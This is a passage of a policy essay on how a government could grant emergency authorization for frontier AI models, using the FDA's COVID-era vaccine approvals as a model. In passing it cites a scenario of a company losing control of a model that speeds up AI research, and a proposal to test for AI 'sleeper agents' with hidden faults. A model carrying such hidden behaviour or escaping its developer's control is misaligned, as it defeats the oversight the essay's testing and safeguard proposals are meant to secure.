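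Delay also does harm. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model through FDA-style approval could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model can help across the whole economy, from drug discovery to finding weaknesses in software. It adds that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, cannot survive a long wait. The FDA's handling of virus tests in February 2020 shows that harm from regulatory delay is possible.

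Staged release and quick repairs are good arguments, but they reduce *L* only for hosted models, not for open weights. The claim about the economy is harder to assess because the article gives no estimate of *b*, and delaying one model by a month means losing only a month of its advantage over its predecessors.

Because AI testing is fast, a government gains little by skipping it. If a thorough set of tests takes five days, omitting them saves five days, far less than the eight months between Pfizer's EUA and its licence. Delays in AI testing are likely to come mainly from a shortage of testers, computing power and realistic tests, all of which a government can pay for before a crisis.

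## What an emergency authorization for AI would need to contain

A government that wanted quick but trustworthy AI reviews in a crisis would have to prepare in advance. It could pay for testers, computing power and realistic tests, as Operation Warp Speed paid for factories. It would also need a legal procedure for using a model before its review was complete, like the FDA's emergency use authorization. The United States has spent little on testing and has no such procedure.

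### Two kinds of Warp Speed

A "Warp Speed for AI" could mean a programme to build AI faster or to test it faster. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed the first in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). His target is AIR-10, an automated researcher that would compress ten years of AI progress into one. The government would define the goal, set the tests for it, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the laboratories from foreign spies. Laye is "certain" that this would produce AIR-10 within a year.

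Laye's main argument is competition with China, where the government directs much of the AI research. He also cites a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts who doubted that Washington could run AI development like the Manhattan Project, because the talent works for private companies. Laye concludes that a partnership like Warp Speed would work better. But Warp Speed paid vaccine makers to do things they would otherwise have put off, whereas AI developers are already competing to move fast.

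Laye has a better case on security. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that a developer that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind its rivals. Public money could remove that risk. But AIR-10 itself is a strange thing to hurry, because in the hypothetical disaster that Wasil and colleagues describe, the company loses control of a model that was already speeding up AI research about tenfold, the rate Laye wants.

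Writing in Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes instead that a federal programme aim to cure cancer before the end of Trump's term. He would also have developers devote at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving users rather than building better AI, with evaluators inside the companies checking that they comply. The 75 per cent rule might slow the riskiest research, but it would not show whether a particular model is safe to use.

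The second kind of programme would spend public money on evaluation, security and safety research, so that review could run alongside development. *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, from the Institute for Progress, proposes a $250 million pilot to test leading companies' models for hidden faults that could make them suddenly refuse requests or attack allies. That is 25 times the annual budget of the government's AI testing centre, but about 2 per cent of what Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a permanent body that would fund research on controlling AI and send urgent warnings to the National Security Council.

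One programme can also combine the two aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would have the leading companies share their plans and safety methods in confidence, but would also speed up the construction of secure government data centres.

Fist, Khan and colleagues set out criteria for measures worth taking now in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. For instance, a measure should have few downsides even if automated AI research proves harmless, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. They are not sure that deliberately slowing AI development would do more good than harm. Testing capacity is a sensible place to start because a government would need it whether or not it chose to slow development.

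Critics doubt that testing achieves much by itself. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She adds that private owners hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so public evaluators would start far behind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for federal oversight reads as a list of duties, although many of them depend on other things being in place first. Both criticisms are fair, but they support funding testing early and then giving the results legal force.

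### An exception needs a rule

American AI developers need no permission to release a model, so they would have no reason to apply for an emergency authorization. Congress would first have to require some kind of review. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

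Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes a more demanding process. A regulator would have to authorize a large model before its developer started training it. If the finished model met the requirements that the regulator and developer had drawn up for it, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating where and how people could use it.

An emergency authorization could then name the requirements that were still unmet. Writing a complete list would be difficult, and Salvador also warns that a company might quietly use an unapproved model internally.

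### Declaring the emergency and limiting the use

The official who declares the emergency should not be someone who wants the model or who evaluates it. Section 564, the law behind EUAs, separates these roles fairly well, but it also allows a declaration based on a potential emergency. An AI law should require an actual emergency, and it should not count a rival country's technical lead as one, because such a lead has no clear end.

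Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government write down in advance what would trigger an emergency plan and what each agency would be responsible for. They also want hotlines staffed by people who understand AI, and regular interviews with developers' employees.

China's written plans go further. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later guidelines define four levels of severity and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues propose strengthening prevention and monitoring by requiring developers to state in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. They compare this to fire-resistant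 building codes, as opposed to fire escapes.

Both papers deal with emergencies that AI causes. They leave open when another kind of emergency, such as a pandemic, would justify using a model early.

The authorization should cover one version of one model, for one task. The FDA's class-wide exemption for antibody tests let in hundreds of products it had never examined. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) contains the closest existing proposal for AI. A developer would have to wait a fixed period, starting at ten days, before using a powerful new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would begin when the developer gave an auditor the model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact weights.

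In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with one incident. For example, it could release a patched model that might counter another model already doing damage. A standards body or legislature would then confirm or revoke the decision. The hash makes it difficult to pass off a different model as the authorized one, because changing the weights changes the hash. But the hash does not cover the instructions, tools and filters that surround a model, so the authorization should list those too.

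### Evidence that nobody can waive

The FDA set its vaccine standard before it saw the results, but only as guidance. For AI, Congress should put a short list of minimum requirements in the statute:

- Reviewers have tested the exact version, with the safeguards its users will have, for the worst harm it could plausibly do in this use.
- The model does the emergency task clearly better than models people can already use.
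- The developer can keep the weights from being stolen.
- The developer has practised switching the model off, and it worked.

Other tests could wait, each with a deadline. If reviewers ran out of time on one of these four, the model would fail.

The closest thing to such a minimum is a voluntary Chinese framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe. It sets "red lines", such as making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, and a model that crosses one can face limits on its release. Article 46 of the EU AI Act formally keeps the whole standard in an emergency, but the whole standard may be too much to check in a few days.

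### Finding independent reviewers

Independent government testing exposed several bad antibody kits in 2020. For frontier models, the Federation of American Scientists would give a similar job to federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that adding an assessor would take time.

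Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the plan includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

Evaluators who already work inside a company would save the most time, because they would know the model on the first day of a crisis. Wasil and colleagues suggest copying the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access employees have, but the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not fully delivered it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

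A government that waits for a crisis before it starts hiring AI experts will get them too late. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI found that even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months. A top-secret clearance can take six months to more than a year, and many AI experts in America cannot get one because they are not citizens. Experts at AI companies often own shares, which creates a conflict of interest, and few would sell them for a few weeks of public service.

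The institute's most ambitious remedy is a reserve corps of experts who already have clearances, train together, and have job protection like that of military reservists. A cheaper one is the "zero-hour" contract, which pays outside experts a retainer so that an agency can call on them immediately. Either would help, but many of these experts would still come from the AI industry. Someone would have to decide whether an OpenAI employee may review an Anthropic model, and a strict conflict-of-interest rule would leave few qualified reviewers.

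### Conditions, reports and an end date

Access should go only to named people doing the named task on the developer's own computers, where the developer can cut them off. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for selecting the "trusted partners" under Executive Order 14409 based on what each partner does.

The FDA could tell vaccine recipients about the risks and let them refuse, but people living near a laboratory have no such choice about the risk that somebody inside it will misuse a model. An emergency authorization for AI would therefore need strict limits on users to provide some of the protection that consent provides in medicine.

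The FDA also required vaccine makers to actively look for harms after authorization. Several AI rules and proposals already set deadlines for reporting incidents. Zhang and colleagues describe the first three below, Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, and The Decoder describes Anthropic's plan.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; five for serious cybersecurity breaches |
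| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | 72 hours, including incidents from internal use |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | 15 days for serious security incidents |

A 15-day deadline for reporting problems would use up half of a 30-day authorization. California's 24-hour deadline is a better model. Users as well as developers should have to report, since a scientist using the system may notice a problem first.

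Access should stop automatically when someone reports a serious problem, and resume only when the reviewers restore it. Whoever wants to continue would then have to justify it, whereas hydroxychloroquine's EUA stayed in force until the FDA revoked it. The regulator should end the authorization altogether if someone steals the weights, if users get around the safeguards, if a safer model can do the job, or if the promised benefit does not appear.

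An emergency authorization should also expire after 30 days unless the regulator renews it based on new evidence. Article 46 of the EU AI Act allows only a "limited period" but does not specify its length. The postponed tests should proceed during those 30 days so that the regulator has more evidence for a renewal than it had for the first authorization.

### Who pays if it goes wrong

The PREP Act shielded vaccine companies from lawsuits but left injured people with poor compensation. AI developers might ask for a similar shield before lending a restricted model to the government. But in passages thezvi quotes, Amodei writes that general AI legislation should make companies pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the AI rules.

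Amodei's rule would suit emergency use too, making a developer liable if it hid a test result or ignored a condition. The government would also need to compensate victims when harm occurred even though everyone had followed the rules. Developers might then refuse less often, and victims would not have to prove negligence. No compensation fund could cover a pandemic that a model helped to start, which is another reason to keep some tests that nobody can waive.

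### A pandemic case, day by day

Suppose a new virus is spreading, and nobody has ever made a vaccine for any virus in its family. Unlike in 2020, finding a vaccine target could take months. A developer has a model that is very good at this work but has held it back because the same knowledge could help someone make a pathogen. The compulsory review has 60 days left, and two vaccine laboratories want the model now.

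| Day | What happens | The answer is no if |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The health secretary declares an emergency that covers vaccine design | The virus is not yet spreading between people |
| 1 | The laboratories name the task and the users; the developer files the hash, the safeguards and all its test results | The developer holds back any results |
| 2 | Reviewers give the same kind of task to released models and specialist tools | One of them does it about as well |
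| 2–5 | Biologists try to get help with making a pathogen; a second team checks the security of the weights and the off switch | They get dangerous help that supervision would not stop in time, or either check fails |
| 6 | Outside advisers meet, partly in private; the regulator decides and publishes its reasons | Any of the four minimum tests is unfinished |
| 7 | Twenty named scientists begin work on the developer's computers | A laboratory cannot supervise its users |
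| 8–20 | Monitors read the logs every day while the postponed tests continue | Someone gets past a safeguard or seeks help outside the task |
| 21 | Reviewers check the model's suggested targets against laboratory results | The targets are no better than the scientists' own |
| 37 | The authorization expires, unless the regulator renews it | The postponed tests are late or have found a serious fault |

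The laboratories get the model 53 days early, but the vaccine arrives 53 days early only if the search for a target is delaying it, because trials and manufacturing take as long as before.

To measure the benefit on day 2, reviewers need a problem whose answer has not been available to any model, such as unpublished results on a related virus. Somebody has to collect such problems before the pandemic. The biologists must also already have their clearances, or the test planned for day 2 will start months late.

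The hardest decision concerns the biologists' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Suppose they make 300 varied attempts and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the chance of success on each attempt is probably below 1 per cent. But someone who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The 300 failures are therefore far too weak a result to justify releasing the model to the public.

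It might be good enough for 20 supervised scientists, because a monitor would probably notice repeated attempts long before the hundredth. But if one dangerous answer would be enough to cause a disaster, reading the logs the next day is too late, and the authorization should be refused even in a pandemic. The developer could still let a few cleared specialists run the laboratories' questions and pass on only the suggested vaccine targets, if the reviewers agreed those were safe to share.

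### Would the fast route become routine?

A legal shortcut may become routine. The FDA's exemption for laboratories' own tests, for example, outlasted the shortage that had justified it. AI developers would have a commercial reason to describe their newest models as emergency tools.

But a government without a lawful fast route will probably improvise one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, point to the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which officials lifted within weeks, after informal negotiations. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls such moves "mad executive scrambles" and says the government often half-reverses them but usually keeps some of the new control.

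Those were restrictions, but officials could improvise a shortcut just as easily. Under the current order, they could finish a 30-day review in a day and publish nothing. The hydroxychloroquine EUA was a bad decision, but it was public and had stated limits, which made it much easier to challenge than a private agreement would be.

An emergency authorization can also be designed to make the fast route unattractive. It would let a developer provide the model to 20 users for 30 days, with no right to sell it to anyone else, and the developer would still have to finish every test. A company that wanted customers would do better to complete the ordinary review. These limits are a weaker deterrent when the government is the customer. An army that wants a model for its own use doesn't care about sales, and its leaders might ignore the procedure or declare one emergency after another.

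Congress is unlikely to create the whole system soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators after the November election, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need. He thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, but overriding a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules, would take 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin sees signs that incident reporting and "kill switches" might get that much support. Meanwhile, agencies could list their own AI experts and use existing contracting powers to put outside ones on retainer.
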